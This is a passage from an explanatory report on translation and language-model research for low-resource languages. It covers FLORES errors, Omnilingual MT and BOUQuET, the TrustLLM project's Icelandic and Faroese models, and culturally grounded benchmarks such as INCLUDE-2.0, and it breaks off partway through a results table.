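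The sample is also small, and it was the first 50 sentences, not a random selection. Only one reader checked each language, so errors can't be distinguished from personal preferences. The South Azerbaijani reader marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences. The reader consistently objected to a missing invisible character that separates certain letters, but people who write the language today vary in whether they use it.

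The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss. If the 50 sentences had been a random sample and the reader's judgements were right, the share of flawless sentences in the full set would very likely be under 11%. Thirteen critical errors are also too many to attribute to taste. The researchers also cite earlier work that corrected FLORES errors in four African languages. Four languages are too few to estimate how many of the 200 have such problems, but anyone relying on a FLORES score for a small language would do well to have a native speaker check some of the references first.

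Some of the difficulty comes from the English sentences. The readers for Asante Twi and Jinghpaw did not know how to translate a sporting "season". Jinghpaw has no accepted word for "pit stop" and no native word for "spring", because Kachin State, where people speak it, does not have four seasons. A test that starts from English news and travel writing measures how well a system can describe English-speaking life in Jinghpaw, but is a much weaker measure of whether it can translate what Jinghpaw speakers themselves talk about.

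The sentences also contain many names. Taguchi and colleagues made fake translations by copying only the names from each English sentence, then adding the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short output. These averaged 0.29 BLEU, which they call non-trivial. That is tiny if it is on the same scale as the paper's other BLEU scores, which range from about 2 to 25. But the padding lowers the score, so copied names may contribute more to the score of a real translation.

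A training experiment is more revealing. The researchers trained the 600-million-parameter NLLB model further on Jinghpaw folktales, dictionary examples and a filtered part of NLLB's own mined data. Its BLEU scores for translation into English changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Folktales and history | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Dialogues | 17.4 | 23.4 |

The gain on folktales is unsurprising, since the model had trained on text from the same collection. The model also improved on the dialogues, which came from a separate language textbook, while its FLORES+ score nearly halved. The dialogue test has only 222 sentences, but a developer who judged the model by FLORES+ alone would have rejected a version that was better at everyday speech.

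### From 200 languages to 1,600

In March 2026, Alastruey and colleagues at Meta presented Omnilingual MT, a family of models that translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. The models come in two forms, both based on Meta's general LLM, Llama 3. OMT-LLaMA is an LLM further trained on many languages and on translation, in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and keeps the separate encoder and decoder of the original NLLB. It translates from almost all of the 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

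The training text differs from NLLB's. It includes Bible translations in about 1,600 languages, dictionary entries in about 1,000, and web pages in more than 2,000. Back-translation supplied about 135 million sentences. New mining supplied only about 100,000, although mining had been central to NLLB. The team also reused much of NLLB's mined data.

The team also paid for a new hand-translated set, MeDLEy, in more than 100 low-resource languages. Linguists wrote its paragraphs to cover a wide range of grammar, such as ways to mark politeness or to say that one person made another do something. Translators could work from any of eight languages, including Spanish, French and Swahili, because in many communities the people who speak a small language best are older and know the national language well but not English. In tests on five African languages, MeDLEy improved translation into English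 more than equal amounts of two other hand-translated sets did. For translation out of English, one or both of the other sets did better.

### Understanding a language and writing it

Alastruey and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for small languages is now that models can often understand a language they cannot write, which they call the generation bottleneck. A model trained on Italian can work out much of a Lombard sentence because many words look similar. To write Lombard, it needs the exact Lombard words, spellings and endings, and its Italian training may lead it to produce Italian instead. Aya Expanse had the same problem when it replied in Kyrgyz to questions in Kazakh.

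Human ratings show the bottleneck. The researchers used an extended version of XSTS to compare OMT-LLaMA with the strongest other system in each of 57 translation directions. In the table, "higher-resource" means at least one million sentences of parallel text.

| Direction | Number rated | Strongest other system | OMT-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-resource to higher-resource | 16 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
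| Lower-resource to higher-resource | 15 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| Higher-resource to lower-resource | 18 | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Lower-resource to lower-resource | 8 | 2.66 | 2.96 |

The other systems scored over a point lower when translating into lower-resource languages than when translating from them, and OMT-LLaMA reduced that gap to about 0.3. With an average just under 3, many translations still get something important wrong. Neither system produced much useful output from Hausa into Kanuri, from Spanish into Tzotzil (spoken in Mexico) or from Purepecha, another Mexican language, into Spanish.

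The number of languages that Omnilingual MT supports therefore depends on the standard. The researchers estimated how many languages each model could translate into English with an average score of at least 2.5 on the human scale, roughly enough to convey the core meaning of most sentences. OMT-LLaMA reached that level in 440 languages, about twice as many as NLLB-200, which reached it in 221. At a stricter standard of 3.5, all the models managed about 130.

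For translation out of English, the figure of 1,200 languages means only that the output in each is better than near-random. The other systems reached that level in 300 to 400 languages. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores cannot judge grammar or naturalness in these languages, so nobody knows how many of the 1,200 have translations good enough to use.

Developers can improve translation for individual languages with further data. For 20 of the hardest languages, more training on parallel text raised the chrF++ score for translation out of English from 24.1 to 28.9 but slightly lowered the score for translation into English. Looking up similar sentences with known translations and adding them to the prompt worked better for translation into English, raising the score from 29.9 to 36.2.

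### BOUQuET and the Gospel of John

Omnilingual MT came with a new test set, BOUQuET, which avoids some of the weaknesses of FLORES. Linguists wrote its text from scratch in eight languages other than English, including Hindi, Indonesian and Egyptian Arabic, and then translated it into English. The sentences form paragraphs that cover eight kinds of writing and speech. Translators received notes on who is speaking and how formally, because the English "you" can be polite or familiar, singular or plural.

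BOUQuET covers 275 languages, and volunteers contributed 18 of them. Translators could start from a language they knew well, and the team found that agencies working only from English delivered poorer translations at higher cost. This finding supports the complaint that FLORES depends too heavily on English.

For most of the 1,600 languages, the Bible is the only available test material. The researchers set aside the Gospel of John for testing and trained the model on other books. John differs more from the other Gospels than they do from each other, but about 30% of its verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. Llama 3 and the other models in the comparison were probably trained on the whole Bible in at least some languages.

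Good results on John therefore show that a model can translate scripture, perhaps partly from memory, but they are weak evidence that it can translate a clinic leaflet or a text message. The comparison may also favour Omnilingual MT, because its developers trained it on Bible text in these languages and the other models may have seen much less. The estimates of 440 and 1,200 languages both come from this test.

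### Comparisons with general LLMs

On BOUQuET, the smallest Omnilingual model roughly matches general models up to 120 times its size. The scores are average chrF++.

| Model | Parameters | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 8 billion | 40.6 | 32.8 |
| OMT-LLaMA | 1 billion | 37.9 | 29.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 3 billion | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 38.3 | 30.8 |
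| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 37.6 | 28.2 |

OMT-LLaMA's advantage comes from low-resource languages. In translation from English into high-resource languages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.7, compared with 60.2 for Llama 3 and 63.6 for GPT-OSS. For low-resource languages, it scored 30.8, compared with 23.7 for Llama 3 and 26.0 for GPT-OSS.

A small version of the 2022 NLLB model also performs well compared with much larger and newer general models. On FLORES+, which mostly covers languages NLLB-200 was built for, it scored 54.2 into English and 43.0 out of English. NLLB's successor, OMT-LLaMA, scored 54.6 and 44.2, so its gains are mostly in new languages.

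NLLB also remains competitive with LLMs that people can run on their own computers. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (Arcan, 2026) tested three LLMs of 3 to 14 billion parameters on translation from English into nine European languages. Specialised systems, including NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, were the strongest overall. The best LLM scored 52.6 chrF++ in Spanish, compared with 53.0 for the larger NLLB model, but was almost 5 points behind it in Romanian.

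None of these comparisons includes the leading commercial models, but *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested one from Google, Gemini 3 Flash. The study had models translate text through a sequence of languages and back, then scored the resulting text. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on sequences of low-resource African and South American ones. The next best model on the low-resource sequences, the Chinese Qwen3.5, scored 43.7. So at least one general model can handle some low-resource languages usefully, but most strong models still cannot.

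The result does not show whether Gemini is better than Omnilingual MT, because the two studies used different languages, texts and scores. The NLLB team did not use round-trip scores because, according to *No Language Left Behind*, they may not correlate well with translation quality and are difficult to replicate. A model could also make an error when translating into another language and undo it when translating back, so a good final text does not guarantee that a speaker of that language would have understood the first translation.

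## How TrustLLM builds models for Germanic languages

TrustLLM set out to build a general model, which has to write each language and know facts as well as translate. Eleven partners from six countries shared about seven million euros for this work, which ran from November 2023 to October 2026. Linköping University coordinated the project, and AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, collected training text and trained the base models. The other partners were:

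- **Germany:** the Fraunhofer institutes, the Jülich research centre and an association of AI companies
- **Denmark:** the University of Copenhagen and the Alexandra Institute
- **Iceland:** the University of Iceland and Miðeind, a language technology company
- **Norway:** the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU)
- **The Netherlands:** the research organisation TNO

Jülich's supercomputing centre worked on faster training and longer inputs, according to Helmholtz's *EU Project TrustLLM* (2024). The University of the Faroe Islands collected Faroese text as an outside collaborator. Miðeind reports that the two Icelandic partners received about a fifth of the project's funding, a large share for a language with fewer than 400,000 speakers.

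### What the project had released by the end

*Powering European languages in AI*, TrustLLM's entry in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, gives the project's aim as "the most powerful and trustworthy LLMs in Europe", trained on more text than any earlier European model. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, the coordinator, defined success as a reference model that attracts attention worldwide. Benjamin Kille of NTNU expected the first models in summer 2024.

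The partners trained a model but do not appear to have published it. By May 2026, CORDIS listed 17 deliverables, including language adapters, training code, filtering software, instruction data and a benchmarking platform, but no pretrained model. In June, the only progress report on CORDIS covered the first half of the project, up to April 2025. The TrustLLM account on Hugging Face belongs to an unrelated benchmark.

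As of early December 2026, five weeks after the project ended, neither the model nor a final report seems to be public. The delay in the report is not unusual, since EU projects usually publish their final reports some time after they finish. The lack of a public model matters more, because an open model was the project's main objective.

CORDIS's progress report, *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*, makes modest claims about the first 18 months, describing the results beyond the state of the art as conference papers and journal articles. Several of those papers, and some later ones, are more informative about small languages than the main model is.

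### Collecting text within EU copyright law

TrustLLM built datasets in Danish, Dutch, Faroese, German, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish. Its software framework, TrustLLM Trove, added quality filters and language identification for Germanic languages to existing open-source tools. A separate program extracted text from web pages while complying with the EU's rules on text and data mining.

Those rules come from a 2019 copyright directive. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research. Anyone else may copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Website owners can opt out with a machine-readable notice. The progress report gives no figures for how much text the project lost to these opt-outs.

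*Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026), a project paper on Icelandic, gives some idea of what a developer can collect from open sources. Einarsson combined nine open collections, including FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, and had 9 billion tokens after removing duplicates. Most of the web collections overlapped heavily. For example, 84% of the Icelandic documents in FineWeb2 had a near-duplicate in another source. Adding a tenth collection later increased the total by only 3.7%.

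Developers therefore seem to have found most of the Icelandic text that is openly available on the web. Any more would have to come from other material, such as the news and books in the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus that Einarsson left out, which are under separate agreements. He published the models but not the combined corpus, because some of the public sources have no stated licence that permits redistribution.

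The partners also needed examples for post-training. An October 2024 presentation by Linköping University describes a website where invited speakers wrote prompts in the seven languages. They could rewrite an English prompt to suit their own language and culture, write a new one, or rate other people's prompts. The goal was 1,000 prompts per language. The presentation cites a 2023 study in which 1,000 high-quality examples were enough to make a model better at following instructions. This approach suits Faroese well because a few people can write 1,000 good prompts, but not billions of words of training text.

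### The main model and its win over Llama 2

The main model has 7.8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens in 17 "Germanic variants". The progress report does not name the variants, but they presumably include separate written forms of one language, such as Norway's Bokmål and Nynorsk.

TrustLLM used less text than it originally promised. By comparison, EuroLLM used 4 trillion tokens and the Swiss Apertus 15 trillion. Very little of TrustLLM's text can have been in the smallest languages. FineWeb2 has about 95 million tokens of Faroese. If TrustLLM found a similar amount and repeated it five times, Faroese would make up only 0.02% of the training text.

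According to CORDIS, the model outperformed "models like Llama-2 7B", which Meta released in 2023. This is a weak result, because a model trained with similar resources on Germanic languages ought to do better in them than Llama 2. Llama 2 is about the same size and was trained on a similar amount of text, about 2 trillion tokens, but roughly 90% of that text was English.

EuroEval, the project's own testing platform, began as ScandEval, a benchmark for Scandinavian languages. By the 2025 report, it covered seven tasks in English and the project's seven languages. Four tasks test understanding: classifying texts, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and identifying names. The other three test summarisation, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Models receive their instructions in the language of the test.

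A single run can give a misleading score, because the result depends on which examples appear in the prompt and which questions are in the test. EuroEval therefore draws both at random ten times and averages the results. It then combines the datasets into a rank score, roughly

rank score = 1 + average of (best model's score − this model's score) / standard deviation

and counts only statistically significant differences. A model that is never significantly worse than the best one scores 1. A model that is two standard deviations behind on half the datasets and level on the rest scores 2. Lower scores are better, and a model's score gets worse when a better competitor appears.

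The October 2024 slides give rank scores for seven of the languages, all but Faroese:

| Language | Best listed model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.94 | 2.46 |
| German | 1.18 | 1.36 | 2.06 | 2.71 |
| Swedish | 1.10 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.90 |
| Danish | 1.12 | 1.46 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
| Dutch | 1.14 | 1.34 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| Norwegian | 1.17 | 1.45 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
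| Icelandic | 1.17 | 2.45 | 3.40 | 4.04 |

Llama 2 7B came last among the listed models in every language, and a version of GPT-4 always came first. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as TrustLLM's model, outperformed Llama 2 7B in every language. So six months before the end of the reporting period, TrustLLM's own coordinator had evidence that Llama 2 was a poor standard of comparison.

The CORDIS report gives no scores for the 7.8-billion-parameter model, and outsiders cannot test it against current models because its weights are not public. Small open models have improved since 2023, so it is probably no longer competitive.

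Benchmarks in small languages also have quality problems. Einarsson cites a 2026 audit by Ingimundarson and colleagues that found severe flaws in machine-translated Icelandic tests. For his own comparison, he used only tasks that people had written in Icelandic or translated by hand.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Training a full model for each small language is expensive and can damage the model's existing abilities. The project instead left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each language. The progress report mentions adapters for Icelandic and Faroese.

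The most common kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a vector x by large matrices of weights. If a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = Wx + s(BAx)

With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. Training changes only these weights. The fixed number s controls the strength of the adapter. After training, developers can add sBA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

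The small size comes at a cost. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16 before B expands them again, so the adapter can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows a richer change but requires more weights:

| Rank | Weights in the adapter | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 50% |

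### Adapting a small model to Icelandic

In *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement*, Kunz (2024) used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to test how large an adapter has to be for a new language. Kunz describes the paper as "associated with" TrustLLM, and CORDIS lists it among the project's publications. A Swedish foundation provided part of the funding.

Kunz trained adapters on 12.5 million tokens of Icelandic web text. She placed some in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and others in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model then wrote introductions to Icelandic radio news stories, with zero, one or five example summaries in the prompt. An automatic score from 0 to 100 measured how close each introduction was in meaning to the original.

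| Adapter | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Attention, rank 32 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 55.4 |
| Attention, rank 256 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 63.0 |
| Feed-forward, rank 32 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| Feed-forward, rank 256 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

Higher ranks generally did better, and adapters worked better in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, even after accounting for the number of weights. Many LoRA tools default to a low rank in the attention layers, which would have made the model worse whenever the prompt included examples. Kunz suspects the cause was training the adapters on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, which may have harmed the model's handling of longer inputs. Restricting a rank-32 attention adapter to the last two layers raised its five-example score from 55.4 to 65.4.

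Putting a single example in the prompt raised the original model's score by 11 points, almost as much as the best adapter did without examples. The Icelandic text was also probably part of Llama's original training data. If so, the adapters made the model more likely to use the Icelandic it had already learned but taught it few new facts about Iceland.

Carefully selected text did not help either. Adapters trained on books, journals, Wikipedia and social media from the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus scored lower than those trained on filtered web text. However, a summary can copy phrases from the article, so this task may not reward good Icelandic very much.

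Oji and Kunz (2025) had less success with language adapters in *How to Tune a Multilingual Encoder Model for Germanic Languages*. With TrustLLM funding, they tested an encoder, a model that reads text but does not generate it, in German, Swedish and Icelandic. The tasks were finding answers in passages, identifying names and judging grammar. They trained an adapter on ordinary text in each language, then trained the model for each task. The language adapters brought no consistent benefit in any language. The largest apparent gain over the best setup without one was 0.7 points, in Icelandic question answering. This was within the normal variation between runs.

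Again, the encoder had probably seen the adaptation text before, and here it also received training examples for each task in the target language. These adapters take little compute to train, but they seem most useful when a model has seen little of the language or when no task examples exist, and both conditions fit Faroese better than Icelandic.

### Which relative helps Faroese most

About 70,000 people speak Faroese, mainly in the Faroe Islands. Its vocabulary and word endings are closest to Icelandic, but its sentence structure is closer to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Because little Faroese text exists, a developer has to choose which of these languages a model should learn first.

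With TrustLLM support, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) compared the options directly in *Family Matters*. They started from two small English models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and trained copies on one Scandinavian language each. They used up to 4 billion tokens per language, but only 1.6 billion were available for Icelandic and 0.5 billion for Nynorsk. They then trained every copy on the Faroese part of FineWeb2 for five passes. They updated all the weights in some copies and used LoRA in others.

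Each test consisted of pairs of texts, one correct and one wrong, as in the grammar test MultiBLiMP. Five tests covered grammar, including verb endings and word order. Another five covered comprehension, such as whether a news story is positive or which phrase in a passage answers a question. The table gives average accuracy for the larger model.

| Trained before Faroese on | Grammar, all weights | Comprehension, all weights | Grammar, LoRA | Comprehension, LoRA |
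|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 89.2 | 66.3 | 92.0 | 71.4 |
| Icelandic | 91.5 | 73.3 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| Danish | 90.2 | 74.3 | 92.3 | 72.6 |
| Swedish | 90.7 | 70.5 | 92.6 | 70.2 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 90.3 | 72.2 | 92.9 | 74.1 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 90.1 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 71.8 |

Icelandic was the best starting language for grammar. Across all tests, model sizes and training methods, it beat Danish in 12 grammar comparisons, lost 6 and tied 2, despite having less than half as much text. This is to be expected, since Icelandic and Faroese verbs, unlike those in the mainland Scandinavian languages, change to agree with their subjects.

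Danish was slightly ahead for comprehension, by 11 comparisons to 9, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Starting from Icelandic instead of English improved grammar in 17 of 20 comparisons but comprehension in only 11. Starting from a related language seems to improve a model's Faroese grammar much more reliably than its comprehension.

Kunz and colleagues also tried to combine the relatives by merging models. Suppose θ₀ is the full set of weights in the English model and θᵢ the set after training on language i. The change for that language is θᵢ − θ₀, and a merged model adds up the changes:

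merged weights = θ₀ + Σ aᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Each aᵢ sets how much one language counts. To reduce the interference between languages described earlier, the method they used also drops the smaller changes and, where the changes for different languages move a weight in opposite directions, keeps only those in the dominant direction.

Merging models worked when training updated all the weights. A merge that favoured Icelandic reached 76.6% on comprehension, compared with 74.3% for the best single-language model. With LoRA, the same merge scored only 70.8%, below the model trained on English alone. Training one LoRA model on all the related languages together was safer, at 73.2%. Developers therefore can't freely combine adapters for separate languages, which is a drawback for a project intended to produce modular models.

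The small Faroese models did surprisingly well against the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus. Every adapted model had a higher average than Apertus on grammar, and the best one almost equalled Apertus's average of 76.8% on comprehension. But on the hardest question-answering test included in the comprehension average, Apertus scored 97.4% and no small model exceeded 75%. The small models made up for this on topics and sentiment, where the result depends on a few probe words. The larger general model would be the better choice for answering questions from a Faroese document.

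Two Faroese linguists also rated text from four of the 360-million-parameter models. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models averaged about 3.9 for using real Faroese words and about 2.9 for making sense. When writing summaries, they often mixed up related languages, as Aya Expanse did with Kazakh and Kyrgyz. One summary began in Faroese, switched to something like Danish or Norwegian, then to something like Icelandic, and then back to Faroese.

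### Translating into Faroese

Researchers in the project found that building on NLLB could work well for translation. *Rethinking Low-Resource MT* (Scalvini, Debess and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of translating English into Faroese. The researchers trained multilingual translation models further on Faroese and tested them against general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-SW3, a model built for Nordic languages.

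Scalvini and colleagues report that the further-trained NLLB model beat most of the LLMs, including some larger ones, in both automatic scores and human ratings. They also improved results by adding training sentences generated by an LLM, so the two approaches can be combined. The LLMs in this comparison are now at least two years old, so the ranking may have changed, but the small model remains much cheaper to run.

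In a companion study, Scalvini, Simonsen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve GPT-4's Faroese without training it further. They gave it example translations of sentences close in meaning to the one it had to translate. Human raters found the results better, but the automatic scores did not show an improvement. CORDIS lists both translation studies as project publications.

### New Icelandic encoders from English ones

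The project's most convincing results appeared in its last month, October 2026, in Einarsson's paper on Icelandic encoders with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Organisations use encoders, which cannot hold a conversation, to sort documents, find names and check grammar. Einarsson did the work within TrustLLM, using computing time the project had won on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, and released the models on Hugging Face.

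IceBERT had been the standard Icelandic encoder since 2022. Einarsson compared it with two versions of the new 1-billion-parameter model, one started from random weights and the other from Ettin, an English encoder of the same shape. The table also includes mmBERT, a general encoder for more than 1,800 languages. The scores use different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Test | mmBERT | IceBERT | New model, random start | New model, English start |
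|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying names | 92.3 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 52.6 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.1 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Detecting sentences with errors | 42.4 | 47.1 | 53.5 | 55.0 |

Even the version trained from random weights was significantly better than IceBERT on all eleven tasks in the study. That version is about six times as large as IceBERT and was trained on more varied text, so the comparison does not show which difference made it better. Training it took about eight and a half hours on 64 graphics processors, which a national research group could afford.

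The English start is the more useful finding for other languages. To make it work, Einarsson gave the English model an Icelandic vocabulary. Each Icelandic token was split into pieces that the English model knew, and its initial vector was the average of the vectors for those pieces. Training on Icelandic then continued as usual. In 170 comparisons with models that had the same amount of Icelandic training, a start of this kind was significantly better in 104 and never significantly worse. (These comparisons include some models that started from mmBERT.)

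Einarsson concludes that a model trained first on English can need as little as an eighth of the Icelandic text, but that figure counts repeated text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 billion tokens, slightly more than the whole corpus, to match a model that had trained on the corpus almost nine times over. At that size, starting from English saved computing time, but the result does not show that less Icelandic text would be enough.

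The evidence that starting with English reduces the need for Icelandic text is better for models with 136 million parameters. At that size, a model trained first on English and then on 2.7 billion tokens of Icelandic was not significantly worse on four tests than one trained on 21.8 billion tokens, drawn with repeats from 9.4 billion distinct tokens. The first model used at least 70% less distinct Icelandic text, though the result for grammatical judgement was uncertain.

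An encoder that started from the multilingual model mmBERT and kept its large vocabulary scored about 5 points lower on question answering than one with the new Icelandic vocabulary, and took 2.8 times as much computation. Building a vocabulary for Icelandic was worthwhile in this case, although earlier experiments found that tokenisers usually have only a modest effect on quality.

### Whether Germanic languages needed the help

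German, Dutch and Swedish are not low-resource languages by any usual definition. German is in the highest class of Joshi's ranking of languages by resources, along with English, and Dutch is one class below. Swedish has 25 billion tokens in FineWeb2, more than 250 times as many as Faroese. If the aim was to help the speakers whom LLMs serve worst, TrustLLM's seven million euros would have helped more in almost any other language family.

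Miðeind says the project focuses particularly on the Germanic languages with fewer speakers, and the work on Icelandic and Faroese supports this. But the project never claimed to choose languages by need alone. The larger languages also have a technical role, because they can supply what the smaller ones lack. The Faroese experiments support that argument for the Scandinavian languages, but they did not include German or Dutch, so they provide no evidence that the project's two largest languages helped the smallest.

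Linköping University also presents the project as a blueprint for other language families. Kunz and colleagues tested part of this idea by repeating their experiments with Northern Sámi and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language spoken in eastern Germany. Training on a related language helped more than training on the language of the surrounding country. Models predicted Northern Sámi better after training on Finnish or Estonian than on Norwegian or Swedish, and Upper Sorbian better after Czech or Polish than after German. Merging again gave the best predictions.

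All of these small languages have a relative with billions of words online, unlike many of the languages that NLLB covers. Yorùbá and Wolof, for example, have no relative with nearly as much text as Danish or Czech. Einarsson's approach of starting from English is more promising for those languages because it doesn't require a relative, but he warns that it may work differently for languages with less text than Icelandic. The method should carry over in part, with smaller gains.

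### Whether a regional model can keep up

General models may improve so quickly that a small regional one is out of date before it is finished. For example, by the time the TrustLLM partners reported that their main model beat Llama 2, GPT-4 had led their own Icelandic ranking for at least six months.

The October 2024 rankings also include models that local developers had adapted from Llama 3. This makes it possible to compare the benefit of local adaptation with that of a larger general model:

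| Language | Local model and its base | Improvement from adaptation | Improvement from Llama 3 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | DanskGPT, 70B | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Norwegian | NorskGPT, 8B | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| Swedish | Flashback, 8B | 0.04 | 0.93 |

Using a model about nine times larger improved the rank score roughly 8 to 23 times as much as adapting a model to the language did. The comparison covers only three models, and EuroEval may not measure what local developers were trying to improve, such as natural style. Still, someone who wanted the best Danish or Norwegian answers in 2024 would have done better with a larger general model.

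Other European projects have also overtaken TrustLLM. In December 2026, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announced a model of similar size, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, with public weights, data and code.

Specialised models have done better on narrow tasks. mmBERT scored far below every dedicated Icelandic encoder on grammatical judgement, and the adapted NLLB model beat most LLMs at Faroese. The specialised models are also small enough for a school, newspaper or ministry to run on its own computers without sending text to a foreign company, which is an advantage even where a commercial model gives slightly better answers.

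The remaining argument for the project is about who controls the technology. Torben Blach, who managed the Alexandra Institute's part in it, told GTS, a network of Danish research institutes, that if Europeans do not accommodate their own languages, "others will seize all the opportunities". A commercial provider can raise its prices or drop support for a language with 70,000 speakers, and users cannot inspect the training data. An open model avoids these problems even if it is less capable.

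This argument holds only if people can obtain the model. It applies fully to the Icelandic encoders and to Oji and Kunz's adapters, which anyone can download, but not yet to the 7.8-billion-parameter model. The project is also not fully independent, since Kunz's Icelandic adapters only work with a model from Meta. The skills, test sets and cleaned-up methods that the partners built up over three years are easier to keep in Europe, and they may prove more useful than the model.

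## What models know about the places where a language is spoken

A model could get full marks on a test translated from English into another language without knowing anything about the country where that language is spoken. Developers often measure a model's ability in other languages with translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test on school, university and professional subjects. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found 28% of MMLU questions need culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that need geographical knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. A question about American history, even perfectly translated into Yorùbá, tests whether a model can read Yorùbá and knows about America, not what it knows about Nigeria.

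Some questions also stop working in translation. *Global PIQA* (2025) presents a test of everyday reasoning built by more than 350 researchers, who translated part of it from English into 131 language varieties. They dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar after finding that at least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both. Two questions about compass directions could not be translated into Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without words for north, south, east and west.

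The European Commission has tried to improve the translations. In 2026 its translation department released EU MMLU, according to Slator (2026), a news site for the translation industry. Professional translators and master's students translated over 1,000 MMLU questions without starting from an AI draft, and revised each other's work. The first release covers 16 of the EU's 24 official languages. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026), a paper on the collaboration, describes work in 11 languages. EU MMLU should be good for comparing how well a model handles each language, because the questions are the same in every language and carefully translated, but it is still a poor guide to what a model knows about Latvia or Portugal.

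To measure what models know about a country, researchers need questions from the country itself. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) used 550 questions from Lithuanian history exams. One question is which language the Third Statute of Lithuania, an old law code, was originally written in. The answer is Ruthenian, a Slavic language. The researchers separated questions about Lithuania from those about general history and machine-translated both sets into English.

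| Model | Lithuania, asked in Lithuanian | General history, asked in Lithuanian | Lithuania, asked in English | General history, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 93% | 90% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 87% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 63% | 57% | 74% |

When asked in Lithuanian, Qwen2.5 scored 13 points lower on Lithuanian history than on general history. The gap was still 10 points in English, so weak Lithuanian explains little of it. GPT-4o scored about equally high on both sets, which suggests that the Lithuanian history questions aren't harder.

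### INCLUDE-2.0 and its four kinds of question

In 2026 Romanou and colleagues applied a similar comparison to 91 languages. Their test, INCLUDE-2.0, has over 220,000 four-option questions from 86 countries. Native speakers and regional associations helped collect them from school and university exams, professional certificates and licence tests. About 78% of the questions were new and unpublished. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them into four kinds. The examples here are invented to fit the definitions.

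| Kind of question | Name in INCLUDE-2.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Region-agnostic | Which organ produces insulin? |
| Answer varies by country | Region-conditional | At what age may a person vote? |
| Widely documented local fact | Region-anchored | What is the capital of Ghana? |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | Region-embedded | Which drum leads this village dance? |

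A question about a country's laws counts as varying by country even if it names the country, because the same question about another country would have a different answer. The last two kinds differ in whether major English reference works reliably record the fact. The Lithuanian statute would probably count as widely documented, although few people outside the region could answer the question.

Two annotators checked the sorting of 100 sampled questions. They agreed with each other on 76% and with GPT-5.5 on an average of 79.5%, so the model's labels seem about as consistent as human ones. But nobody measured how often the facts appear in English sources. GPT-5.5 might tend to label facts as local because it cannot recall them, which would exaggerate how badly models do on local facts.

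### Scores by kind of knowledge

These scores are for questions in their original language. Every language counts equally in the averages, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented | Mainly local sources | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
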